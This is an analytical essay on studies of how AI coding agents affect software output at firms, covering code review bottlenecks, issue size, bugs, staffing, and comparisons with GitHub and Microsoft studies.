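Finished work may also have lagged behind code. An engineer can write more code on the day the agent arrives, but the firm resolves the issue only after review, testing and deployment. Jellyfish similarly suggested, in discussing the January version, that it might be too soon to see effects on business results. A delay of a few weeks can't explain much by itself, because after those weeks firms would finish work at the new, higher rate. Delay could explain more if firms took months to reorganize around the agents. In that case, the gain should be larger among firms that had used agents for a year than among firms that had used them for three months, even in the same calendar month.

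Another possibility is that the sample or the method changed. The November interval seems to be wider than the August one, although the study had more months of data. Even if the August estimate had been exactly zero, its standard error would have been only about 6 percentage points, compared with about 7 in November. Extra data normally make an estimate more precise, so something else probably changed. Agents may have helped some firms far more than others by the summer, or there may have been too few firms left without agents for a good comparison. Chen and Stratton may also have switched to a less precise estimator. Applying the November method to the months up to March 2026 would help tell these explanations apart. If it gave 10%, the new months would have contributed little.

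For assistants, the August estimate for resolved issues was already close to zero, and it stayed there. Calculating a pass-through for them isn't useful because their 12% gain in lines of code was not significant either, and dividing one number that could be zero by another could give almost any ratio.

### Did the issues get bigger?

Counting issues would understate the gain from AI if firms started putting more work into each issue. For example, a company might have filed separate issues for exporting invoices as PDFs, exporting them as spreadsheets and sending them by email. Once an agent can do all three in a day, the product manager might file a single issue called "invoice exports". The company's count would fall from three to one even though it shipped the same software.

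To test whether the size of issues changed, Chen and Stratton use machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each one. The time engineers actually spend could hide a change in size. If an agent halves the time needed for any given task and the tasks become twice as large, each issue takes as long as before. In the August version, they found no evidence that adoption changed the average predicted time.

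The prediction gives each issue a size that doesn't depend on how quickly someone finished it. Suppose a firm resolves 100 issues a month with an average predicted length of three days, or 300 days of work. After adopting an agent, it resolves 104. If the average predicted length is still three days, the firm now completes 312 days of work, a gain of 4%. For finished work to rise by 30%, as lines of code did, the total would have to reach 390 days, which means the average predicted length would rise from 3 days to 3.75.

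To close the gap, issues would have to be 25% bigger at the August point estimate and 16% bigger (1.30/1.12) at the August ceiling, where 12% more issues are resolved. Whether the check rules out growth of that size depends on how precise it is and how accurately the model estimates the size of an issue.

### How a model reads 17 million issues

In their earlier post, Chen and Stratton used the text of Jira issues to sort them by type of work, not to predict how long they take. GPT-4o-mini labelled a 1% sample, about 170,000 issues, by task category and by the technical, executive (such as planning and making decisions under ambiguity) and collaborative skills involved.

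Chen and Stratton then used Sentence-BERT, a type of language model, to turn each description into a list of 384 numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so "Export invoice as PDF" and "Let users download bills" should be close together even though they share no words. Finally, they trained the neural network, which had three inner layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to predict GPT-4o-mini's labels from the embeddings. The trained network could label the remaining issues far more cheaply than a large language model could label all 17 million.

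A model that predicts duration could use the same embeddings, but it would need to train on times instead of categories. Jira already records when people opened and resolved past issues, so this training wouldn't rely on a language model's labels. But an issue can stay open for a month while the engineer spends two days on it. A model trained on the dates alone would partly predict how long issues wait, and it might estimate less work for an urgent, difficult repair than for a trivial request that nobody got around to.

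The model should be trained only on issues from the period when people resolved them without AI. If it were also trained on later issues, its predictions could reflect how quickly agents finish certain large tasks. The average predicted length might then stay flat even as the issues got larger.

### What could fool the length check

The size of an issue is often hard to judge from its text. "Improve invoice exports" could take an hour or a month. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic test in which people and Claude 4.5 Sonnet estimated how long software tasks in Jira tickets would take. The correlation with the true times was 0.67 for people and 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude, measured on a logarithmic scale, which treats doubling and halving as equally large errors.

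The analysis itself did better by giving a language model more information. The model read transcripts of engineers working with coding agents and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with 34 estimates by staff, and were typically within a factor of two or three of them. The sample is small, and the staff figures are estimates too, not measured times. But it makes sense that a record of the work is a better guide to its size than a description written beforehand.

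Random errors would not matter much when Chen and Stratton average over millions of issues, but a weak predictor also tends to understate real changes. When a model can explain only part of why some issues take longer than others, it minimizes its errors by keeping its predictions close to the average. As a rough guide, the share of a real change that appears in the predictions equals the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.47, that share is 22%, so if issues really became 25% bigger, the average predicted length would rise by only about 5%, which could be hard to detect. Chen and Stratton's model may be more accurate than Claude was in the Anthropic test, since it can learn from the firms' own records, but it would still tend to understate real changes.

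The work on an issue can also grow after someone writes the description. An engineer who picks up the PDF export might have the agent add support for foreign currencies and a full set of tests, without editing the description. The model would then predict the same length as before. This seems quite likely with agents, because asking for more takes little effort. It would also fit the rise in code per resolved issue, which was about 25% in August and 27% in November (1.44/1.137).

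Neither the count of issues nor the length check would show whether the extra code made the software better. Finding out would require examining the work itself. For example, researchers could take a few hundred issues from before and after adoption, hide the dates, and ask experienced engineers to judge how much each finished change does.

AI may also have changed how people write issues. A product manager can use a chatbot to turn one line into a page of requirements. If longer descriptions went with larger tasks in the training data, the model would predict a larger task for the same request. This false increase could hide a real decrease in size, for example if firms were also splitting their work into smaller issues. However, the version of Sentence-BERT in the earlier post processes only the first 256 word pieces by default, so a duration model built on it would not use the rest of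 a long description.

Despite these weaknesses, the model should have detected an obvious change in the kind of issues firms filed, such as a switch from small repairs to rebuilding whole products. According to Jellyfish, the January version also found no shift towards higher-value work. A dramatic change in what firms worked on is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but engineers may have gradually done more for each issue.

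### Bugs count as issues too

A rise in resolved issues could be a bad sign if the additional issues are bugs. Suppose a firm resolves 100 issues a month, of which 80 are new features or improvements and 20 are bugs. After it adopts an agent, its new code contains more mistakes, and it resolves 110 issues a month, including 30 bugs. The count has risen by 10%, but customers get the same number of new features and improvements as before and run into more bugs.

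The bug reports show no sign of this. Woodruff reports that in the November version, bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and the estimated change was slightly negative. If the number of reports stayed the same while pull requests rose by 35.7%, bug reports per pull request fell by about 26%.

This is encouraging, but bug reports have some of the same weaknesses as other issues. An engineer who finds a bug may have an agent fix it at once and never report it. Reports also arrive late, since a customer may not use a feature until months after its release. The newest code in the November data was only days old when the data ended, so the result would be more convincing if it also held for code that had been in use for at least six months. Firms could also be reporting more bugs in AI-written code and fewer in older code, in which case the total would not show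 the problem.

### The same software with fewer people

A firm could use its gains to produce the same output with fewer engineers rather than to build more, and a study that measured only total output would miss that benefit. Chen and Stratton mention that some companies have announced layoffs because of AI while others have announced more hiring. An average effect near zero could therefore result from large changes in opposite directions.

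Neither of the August estimates for employment was significant, but they ruled out declines of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineering employment. The 2.9% limit is a fairly tight limit on engineering cuts only at firms where engineers are a large share of the staff. If engineers are half the staff and no other jobs change, a 2.9% fall in total employment is a 5.8% fall in engineering jobs.

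The output estimate also limits how much firms could have cut staff without reducing output. If a firm cut its engineering staff by 13.8% and still resolved the same number of issues, each remaining engineer would resolve 16% more (1/0.862). That is above the August ceiling of 12%, assuming the ceiling applies to issues per worker, as the 0.12 figure does. Under that ceiling, the largest cut that wouldn't reduce total output is about 11%. The August data are therefore consistent with firms taking some of their gains as smaller teams, but not with the 23% cut that a 30% gain in code would have allowed.

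Employment also tends to change more slowly than code. A firm that wants fewer engineers may stop replacing some of those who leave. If 12% of its engineers leave each year and it replaces half of them, its engineering staff shrinks by 6% a year. Few firms in the August data had used an agent for a year, and a 6% decline is well within the range that Chen and Stratton could not rule out.

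## Testing whether code review explains the gap

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and finished software to review, which holds up the extra code. Osmani explains in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that review used to keep pace because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it. Agents have made writing code much faster, but people still read it at the same speed.

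If code review explains the gap, pull requests should take longer to get through review after a firm adopts agents, and the firm should move people from coding to reviewing. Firms whose reviewers had time to spare should also turn a larger share of their extra code into finished software than firms whose reviewers were already busy. If deployment were the bottleneck instead, code would pile up after approval rather than before it. If agents mainly added longer tests to the same features, pull requests would get bigger, but there wouldn't be many more of them.

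### How reviews changed

The table gives the estimated changes after firms adopted agents. Pipeline Mag reported the figures from the August version, and Woodruff reported those from the November version.

| Measure | August | November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review time (in November, from submission to approval) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Waiting for a reviewer | | +59.9% |
| Active review | | +58.5% |
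| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | +12 points, from 13% | |
| Size of pull requests | no significant change | |
| Share of workers who review | +14% | |
| Review labour | | +43.4% |
| Coding labour | | −22.7% |

Reviews took longer and more people did them, as the bottleneck explanation predicts. A rough calculation with the August figures illustrates what this meant for reviewers. Assume that someone reads every pull request once, and reads each one sent back exactly once more. The average number of readings per request then rises from 1.13 to 1.25, and there are 23% more requests:

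1.23 × 1.25 ÷ 1.13 = 1.36

Reviewers as a group have 36% more readings to do. If 14% more people share them, each person has about 19% more (1.36/1.14). The true increase could be larger, because some requests go back several times and a new reviewer may handle only one or two a month.

In the November figures, time to approval rose by less than both waiting time and active review time, which could not happen if it consisted only of those two. There may be a third component, or Chen and Stratton may have measured the three times on different sets of pull requests.

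"Active review" probably runs from a reviewer's first response to the approval, which would include nights, meetings and the hours the engineer spends making fixes. If it measured only the time reviewers spend reading, a 58.5% increase per request and 35.7% more requests would have more than doubled review work (1.585 × 1.357 = 2.15), but review labour rose by only 43.4%.

The labour figures are estimates too, since Jellyfish has no timesheets. If the total time spent on coding and review stayed the same, the figures imply that review took about a third of it before adoption and half afterwards. If review started from a smaller share, some of the coding time must have gone to other work, such as planning. Either way, the agents' effect on coding speed is larger than the 44% rise in lines, because firms used 22.7% less coding labour to produce them. That is 86% more lines per unit of coding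 labour (1.44/0.773).

Many people in the industry describe the same problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Of the respondents, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. 38% said reviews had slowed since their organizations adopted AI, while 25% said they had sped up. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so has an interest in review capacity being seen as a bottleneck.

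In the same survey, 67% said that pull requests had grown, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant change in size. The two results are compatible. The August estimates imply a 6% rise in code per request, which may be too small to distinguish from zero, and a respondent could answer yes to growth of any size.

### Do longer reviews mean less finished software?

A team can take longer over each review and still approve everything that its engineers submit. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, in which requests arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, the average time from submission to approval is:

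1 ÷ (requests reviewers can handle per week − requests submitted per week)

Suppose engineers submit 20 pull requests a week and reviewers can handle 34. A request then spends an average of 1/14 of a week in review, including waiting. If agents raise submissions by 23%, to 24.6, the average rises by 49%, to 1/9.4 of a week. That increase happens to match the August estimate, but these reviewers still approve every request, and 23% more code gets through. Delays rise because reviewers are busy more of the time, so a new request is more likely to have others ahead of it.

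Review does limit output in the earlier example of a team that could review only 22 requests a week. After 20 weeks, 52 requests would be waiting, which is more than two weeks of reviewing.

When reviewers have enough capacity, review time rises soon after adoption and levels off, but when they don't, it keeps rising until the firm moves people to review or engineers submit less. A plot of review time by month since adoption would help distinguish these cases. It would understate the recent increase, though, because requests still waiting when the data end have no approval time.

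A more direct test is to count merged pull requests. If merges rose by about 23%, as submissions did in August, review slowed the extra code but didn't stop it. The gap in finished work must then arise later, or because engineers put more code into each issue. If merges rose by only a few percent, the extra code was held up before it reached the main codebase.

Data from CircleCI, which automatically builds and tests code, suggest that a lot of code does get stuck there. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that CircleCI analyzed 28 million runs and found that total activity rose 59%, while activity on the main codebase fell 7% for the median team. A review bottleneck could cause this pattern, but so could failing tests. The share of builds that succeeded fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

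Testing and review are hard to separate in the Jellyfish measures. If a pull request fails its automatic tests, a reviewer may not look at it until the engineer has fixed it, and the time spent on the fix counts as waiting. Measuring the wait from when the tests pass would exclude that time. If the wait still rose by close to 60%, reviewers would be the main cause of the delay.

### More drafts or worse drafts?

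In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI affects both how much draft code engineers produce and how good it is. A draft here is a pull request before review. Agents let engineers produce more drafts in the same time, so reviewers have more to read. Agents can also change how much correction each draft needs, so each review may take longer. Either change can use up the reviewers' time, making output grow more slowly than draft code.

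An invented example, much simpler than the paper's model, shows how the two channels work. A team has 400 working hours a week, and each pull request takes six hours to write and two to review, so the team finishes 50 a week and spends 100 hours on review. An agent then halves the writing time.

| Situation | Hours to write | Hours to review | Finished per week if everyone can review | Finished per week if review is limited to 100 hours |
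| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the agent | 6 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| More drafts, same quality | 3 | 2 | 80 | 50 |
| More drafts, lower quality | 3 | 3 | 67 | 33 |

If draft quality stays the same and anyone can review, the team moves 60 hours from coding to review and finishes 60% more work. If no one can move to review, engineers write 100 drafts a week but reviewers still approve 50, so output doesn't change. With worse drafts and no extra reviewers, output falls by a third.

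Firms are probably somewhere between the last two columns. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews in the November data. Woodruff says this share would be 17.2% if firms picked reviewers at random, but the two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the 17.2% may just be the share of reviews by people who didn't know the code. Even without the comparison, the 82.8% suggests that a firm can't quickly double its review capacity by hiring, because new engineers need time to learn the code. LeadDev's respondents describe a similar shortage of knowledge, with only 18% saying that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

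The cause of the delay determines which remedy will work. If the problem is the number of drafts, a firm can train more reviewers or ask engineers to submit only the most useful changes. In the example, letting everyone review raises output from 50 to 80. If drafts are also worse, the same step raises output only to 67, and the firm needs better drafts to get the rest. Chen and Stratton write that relief from the quality problem "would require improvements in the technology itself". This seems slightly too strong, since engineers could also correct the agent's code before submitting it. They would lose some of the time the agent saved them, but the work would no longer fall on the few people who can approve it.

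Pipeline Mag argues that quality is the main problem, because reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of requests even though the requests were no bigger. The size result is weak support, because reviewers had 23% more requests to read, so the total volume still rose. The rise in the share sent back is better evidence, because reviewers who were merely overloaded would be more likely to skim and so ask for fewer changes.

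The 35% rise in comments may not support the same conclusion, because AI review tools could have written many of them. According to Pipeline Mag, such tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If that share was zero before firms adopted agents and the 35% estimate counts all comments, people wrote only about 3.5% more comments per request (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.035). AI tools are much less likely to explain the 12-point rise in the share of requests sent back. They appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, so they could not account for the whole rise even if they had sent back every one of those.

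The November labour estimates suggest that review labour rose mainly because there were more pull requests. Review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, so each request took about 6% more labour (1.434/1.357). But if reviewers had no more time, the 6% figure would understate how much work the drafts needed.

So both channels probably contribute, but firm-wide averages can't show how much each one does. Comparing pull requests within the same firm would be more informative. If agents' drafts are worse, reviewers should send back agent-written requests more often but treat human-written ones as before. If there are simply too many drafts, human-written requests should wait longer too. The main difficulty is again identifying agent-written code.

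Another approach is to compare agents with each other. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five autonomous agents in real projects, found that on several measures code quality and later maintenance differed more between agents than between agents and people. The study covers agents that open pull requests under their own names, so its results may not apply to the supervised tools in the August data. If they do apply, a firm could ease the pressure on its reviewers by switching agents, and Chen and Stratton should find that send-back rates differ between firms using different tools.

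Drafts could get worse without making the finished software worse if reviewers catch the extra mistakes. This would be consistent with the flat bug reports in the November version and with Jellyfish's remark that code quality did not seem to suffer in the January version. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-written code by approving it without checking it properly, but withdrew the claim after reading that reviews had become longer and drawn more comments.

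### Did firms tighten their rules?

Reviewers would also send back more requests if their standards had risen while the code stayed the same. For example, one interviewed engineer's company introduced a senior-approval rule after its AI-related outages.

The junior engineer who described that rule also gave one of the clearest accounts of the bottleneck. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week. "Code review was still the bottleneck," the junior engineer said. With weekly reviews, a finished request waits half a week on average even if nothing else is in the queue. The account fits a shortage of reviewers, but the company's rule may have caused or worsened it.

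The study's 21 interviews can reveal causes that the records don't contain, such as a new rule or a reviewer who is available only once a week, but they are a poor guide to how common those causes are. Even if the interviewees were a random sample from 21 different firms and one of them mentioned a new rule, the share of firms with that rule could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 24%. The interviews are still likely to pick up a widespread practice. If 10% of firms had the rule and interviewees always mentioned it, such a sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one mention.

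Formal rules are probably not the main reason reviewers sent back more requests. In the LeadDev survey, only 14% of respondents said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organizations applied guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself. If many firms had restricted approval to senior engineers, the share of workers doing reviews might have fallen, but it rose by 14%. The increase isn't conclusive, because a firm could require a senior engineer's approval in addition to the usual review.

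Reviewers may also have become stricter without any new rule. Someone who knows that an agent wrote the code may read it more suspiciously, or ask for changes because the developer who submitted it can't explain it. An experiment could test the first possibility by giving reviewers identical changes and telling half of them that a person wrote the code. Chen and Stratton could use the Jellyfish records to check whether reviews slowed suddenly at particular firms some months after adoption. A new rule would make review times jump on the date it took effect, while a growing volume of code would usually raise them gradually.

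The survey also suggests that reviewers send some work back because nobody had agreed to it. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, Gill says, review is the only filter left. If he is right, some of the requests sent back contain good code for features that the team doesn't want in that form. Teams could fix that by deciding earlier what to build, but not by using a better coding agent.

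### AI review tools

Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of firms in the study had used AI code review tools by March 2026, and Woodruff gives 79.1% for the November version. These figures can include firms where only one team uses such a tool. Although most firms had used the tools, they appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

The AI review tools commented on 10.8% of requests but wrote 23.3% of all comments. On the requests where they commented, they left on average more than twice as many comments as the average request receives from people and tools combined. This may add to people's work, since 74% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said that a person always or usually checks what an AI review tool flags.

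Firms were using AI review on too few pull requests to make much difference, so the August results don't show that it fails to relieve the bottleneck. Some use may also be missing from the records. For example, Osmani has coding agents sort through batches of incoming pull requests, which they can do without leaving comments.

Jellyfish tested AI review by turning on Cursor's Bugbot for 18 of its own engineers. They completed more than twice as many pull requests but didn't write more code. Jellyfish attributes the increase to a change in how they shipped code, and warns that more pull requests do not automatically mean more productivity. If the same amount of code goes into twice as many requests, each is half the size on average. Smaller requests are easier to review, so this may be a real improvement, even though the amount of software didn't double.

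How much firms can rely on these tools also depends on whether the same agent writes and reviews the code. Kerner reports that 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those same agents wrote. An agent that misunderstood the task when writing the code may misunderstand it again when reviewing the code. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst, told Kerner that AI can help with review, but the agent that wrote the code should not be the final check on it.

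### The projection to 2031

The November version projects software output over the next five years. According to Woodruff, if review keeps its present pace, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its starting level. These increases average about 10% and 35% a year.

The invented example shows why growth levels off in the first scenario. With three hours of review per request, the team finishes 67 requests a week. If agents made writing code instantaneous, the team could spend all 400 hours on review and would still finish only 133. Each further improvement in coding adds less, because review takes up a growing share of the work.

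For the same staff to finish 4.4 times as many requests as those 67, the total time per request would have to fall from six hours to about 1.4. If writing and review sped up equally, each would have to become 4.4 times as fast. If writing took no time, review would still have to become 2.2 times as fast. Even that is a demanding assumption, since review became slower in the data. Speeding it up that much would require agents whose drafts need much less checking, or AI reviewers that firms trust to approve most changes without a person.

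Both figures also assume that coding keeps speeding up for five years, that firms respond to faster coding much as they did up to August 2026, and that no other step becomes the new bottleneck. The last assumption matters most for the 341.4% scenario, because a firm that could write and review four times as much software would also need to decide what to build, to test and deploy it, and to find customers who wanted it. The starting point is uncertain too, since the November estimate for resolved issues was only borderline significant. The gap between the scenarios is therefore better evidence of the importance of review speed in the model than of what firms will produce in 2031.

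Woodruff worries that the larger figure will encourage managers to make review look faster without improving it, for example by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for how quickly teams merge code. Time to approval would fall, just as it would if smaller changes and better tests made the code easier to check. A firm could tell the difference by tracking how many defects reach its customers, but only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations do this.

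## Checking the estimates against studies with other designs

Chen and Stratton's estimates all depend on the same Jellyfish records and adoption dates. Researchers using other data have different sources of error. If they get similar results, Chen and Stratton's findings are less likely to be due to a quirk of Jellyfish's customers or of the way the two dated adoption.

Four studies are useful for checking the estimates. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed individual GitHub developers from writing code to releasing software. Savelieva, Murphy-Hill and Butler, all at Microsoft, estimated how command-line agents, which take typed instructions in a terminal window, affected the company's engineers. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) studied people who began using Claude Code on GitHub. In *Shifting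 Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool for email, documents and meetings that is a different product from GitHub Copilot.

| Study | Who counts as treated | What sets the adoption date | Comparison group | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and Stratton | Everyone at a firm that has adopted | The firm's adoption of the tool | Firms that adopt later or never | Lines, commits, pull requests, resolved issues and epics |
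| *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* | Individual adopters | A subscription, the first recorded use or the first trace in public code | Similar developers one year earlier | Every stage from lines to releases |
| Savelieva (main estimate) | Engineers who used either of two agents in the week of January 5, 2026 | January 5 for everyone | Engineers who never used either agent | Merged pull requests |
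| Quispe and Xu | Individual adopters | The first commit that lists Claude as co-author | Developers who adopt later | Programming languages used |
| Dillon and colleagues | Workers who won a licence by lottery | The month the firm handed out licences | Other participants at the same firm | Time spent on email, documents and meetings |

Only Dillon and colleagues randomly assigned access to the tool, and their trial isn't about programming. The other four studies depend on assumptions about why people or firms adopted when they did.

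### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate separate effects for three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types. A "sync" agent, such as Claude Code on an engineer's own computer, edits files while the engineer supervises. An "async" agent works unattended and returns a pull request.

They match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active exactly one year earlier. Someone who adopted an agent on September 10, 2025 might be paired with someone who opened a pull request on September 10, 2024 and had made about as many commits in the preceding weeks. They go back a year partly because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a public trace, and partly because people who still had no agent by then may have been less active developers anyway.

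The disadvantage is that anything else that made activity grow faster in 2025 than in 2024 counts as an effect of the tool. Chen and Stratton avoid this problem by comparing firms in the same months, but their estimates are more vulnerable to untracked AI use in the comparison group.

These are the estimated gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
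| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Sync agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Async agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not estimated |

The study's headline figures are running totals of the commits column: about 40% for autocomplete, 140% with sync agents added and 180% with all three. The totals for all three are about 50% for projects and 30% for releases. These figures come from the May 27, 2026 version of the study. Eastwood's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, gives the same figures.

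The 180% increase in commits is a sum of effects on different people, because the autocomplete users subscribed in 2022 and the agent users adopted agents in 2025. The 30% increase in releases also leaves out async agents, which can't release software themselves. Excluding them from the commit figure too leaves about 145% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a steep fall.

The release estimate also covers a small and unusual group of developers. The method leaves out anyone who released nothing in the weeks before adoption, so only about 12% of the agent adopters in the commit estimate are in the release estimate. Developers who release regularly may gain less from agents at every stage. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since even the most active quarter of developers made 62% more commits with sync agents.

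### A formula for the shrinking gains

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the effort stays the same, the gain at the next stage is:

G(next) = [θ × G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- G is output at one stage divided by its level without AI, so a 228% gain in lines is a G of 3.28.
- θ is how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in the output of the stage before.
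- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily output from the previous stage can replace human effort.

They chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which give ρ = −3. Starting from the 228% gain in lines, the formula gives gains of 54% in files changed, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. Most of these are close to the estimates. The fit is only modest evidence for the model, because two adjustable parameters can match five numbers fairly easily.

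Because σ is so far below 1, extra code substitutes poorly for human effort, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. The formula therefore predicts 9% for sync agents, but the estimate is 20%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang take gaps like this as a sign that agents help directly with later stages as well as with writing code.

They also looked at what happened after release, which Chen and Stratton's data don't cover. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000 to 50,000 before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Each month's new apps received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months as before, and the share of apps with fewer than 10 ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or customers may not have found them yet.

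### Why the code effects dwarf the Harvard ones

Chen and Stratton estimated in August that agents raised commits by 20%, compared with 109% for sync agents on GitHub. The estimates differ partly because Chen and Stratton's firm-wide average includes engineers who don't use the tool.

Another part comes from how the two studies calculate an average. Demirer, Musolff and Yang average the developers' individual percentage gains. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, although total commits rise by only 11%. Chen and Stratton's method is closer to calculating the percentage rise in total commits.

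Weighting matters a lot on GitHub, where the least active developers gained most. With sync agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers, who averaged 0.4 commits a week, and by 62% in the most active quarter, who averaged about 21. Weighting the four groups by how much they already committed lowers the overall gain to about 70%.

The effect on lines of code is even more sensitive to small baselines. Someone who normally changes 50 lines a week and then has an agent write a 1,000-line program records a gain of about 2,000%. The GitHub figures also include deleted lines, while Chen and Stratton count only added ones.

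Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To see how much this matters, Demirer, Musolff and Yang applied their method to two products without AI. For GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, the gain in commits faded until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Docker, a tool for packaging software so that it runs on any computer, the gain settled at 23%. Because Docker may itself raise productivity, they treat 23% as an upper limit on this bias. A bias of that size is too small to explain a gain of 109%, but it is larger than the August estimate for commits.

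By a rough calculation, these differences could be enough to reconcile the two sets of estimates. Subtracting the full 23% from the weighted gain of 70% leaves 47%. If we guess that half of a firm's engineers used the agent and the rest worked as before, the firm's commits would rise by about 23%.

The studies agree more closely on how the increase in later output compares with the increase in pull requests. On GitHub, sync agents raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%, so the increase in releases was about 31% as large. In the Harvard study, the increase in resolved issues was about 17% as large as the increase in pull requests in August and 38% as large in November, although releases and issues are different units.

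The Chen–Stratton study and the GitHub data differ on what happens before developers submit a pull request. At Chen and Stratton's firms, lines of code and pull requests rose by similar percentages. On GitHub, most of the gain in lines had already disappeared by the time developers submitted their work. With autocomplete, pull requests there rose by 11% and releases by 10%, so almost none of the loss came after submission. A shortage of reviewers can't be the main reason for that pattern, because review happens after submission.

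### Merged pull requests at Microsoft

Microsoft gave many of its engineers access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Savelieva and colleagues had usage records for tens of thousands of engineers, so they didn't have to infer adoption from traces in code. Their main estimate covers people who used either tool between January 5 and 11.

To predict what these early adopters would have done without the tools, the researchers randomly split a sample of engineers who never used the tools into ten groups. They fitted a statistical model to 15 months of earlier data to estimate how the adopters' pull requests normally rose and fell with those of the ten groups. If the groups' output rose by 5% in a later week and the adopters' output had usually moved in step with theirs, the model would predict a 5% rise for the adopters too, and the researchers would count any increase beyond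 that as the effect of the tools.

From January 5 to April 29, adopters merged 24% more pull requests than the model predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. The estimate was −1.1%, with an interval that included zero, so adopters had not already been pulling ahead that autumn.

The Microsoft estimate of 24% is almost the same as Chen and Stratton's August estimate of 23% for agents, and their November estimate of 35.7% is just above the top of the Microsoft interval. The match is encouraging but partly a coincidence, because the studies measure different things. The Microsoft estimate is for early users who were already merging code regularly. If half the engineers used the tools and gained 24%, a firm-wide estimate would be 12%.

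The effect per user may be smaller at Microsoft partly because engineers already had GitHub Copilot, including its agent mode, in their code editors. The 24% is what command-line agents added to that. Some of Chen and Stratton's firms probably had no agent before adoption, so they had more to gain.

Microsoft's non-users are colleagues of the users, so comparing the two groups would overstate the benefit if extra reviewing left the non-users less time to code. Chen and Stratton avoid this problem by comparing firms.

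Savelieva and colleagues count only pull requests merged within 28 days, so a good deal of extra code got through review at Microsoft. Review may still have been a bottleneck, because submissions may have risen by much more than 24%.

The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with and without an agent. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on at least five. The researchers warn that engineers may use agents more in weeks when the work is easier, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the agents.

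Differences between tools are equally hard to interpret. In the same kind of comparison, Copilot CLI users merged 25% more in weeks when they used the tool, and Claude Code users merged 11% more. On GitHub, Claude Code had by far the largest effect on commits, 199%, compared with 43% for Copilot's sync agent. The reversal probably reflects who uses each tool, and for what, more than which tool is better. The Microsoft authors also acknowledge an interest in the result, since their employer owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

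### What staggered adoption cannot prove

Quispe and Xu apply Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator, one of the newer methods for staggered adoption, to 5,346 GitHub developers. They compare developers who adopted Claude Code between April and September 2025 with later adopters who had not yet started using it. In the month of adoption, developers used 2.5 more programming languages than expected. They had used an average of 0.9 before adopting.

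Quispe and Xu don't claim that Claude Code caused that large jump. A developer who decides to build an app in Rust, an unfamiliar language, may install Claude Code for that reason. The first Claude commit and the first Rust commit then appear together, even if the developer would have learned Rust anyway. Using later adopters as the comparison group doesn't solve this problem, because they weren't starting a Rust project that month.

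Quispe and Xu made several checks. In one, they removed every commit that listed Claude as co-author, and about two-thirds of the effect on the number of languages remained. This shows that the increase isn't just the agent's own output. But a developer who had started a Rust project for other reasons would also write some Rust without the agent's help, so the check can't establish what caused the change. Quispe and Xu call their results "event-time associations".

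The same objection applies less strongly to Chen and Stratton, because companies buy tools slowly and a purchase is less likely to go through on the first day of a project than an individual's download is.

### What random assignment adds

A lottery removes this problem, because people about to start a big project are as likely to lose as to win. Dillon and colleagues randomly gave about half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms access to Microsoft 365 Copilot for six months. Since winners and losers worked at the same firms, a reorganization or a new manager would affect both groups.

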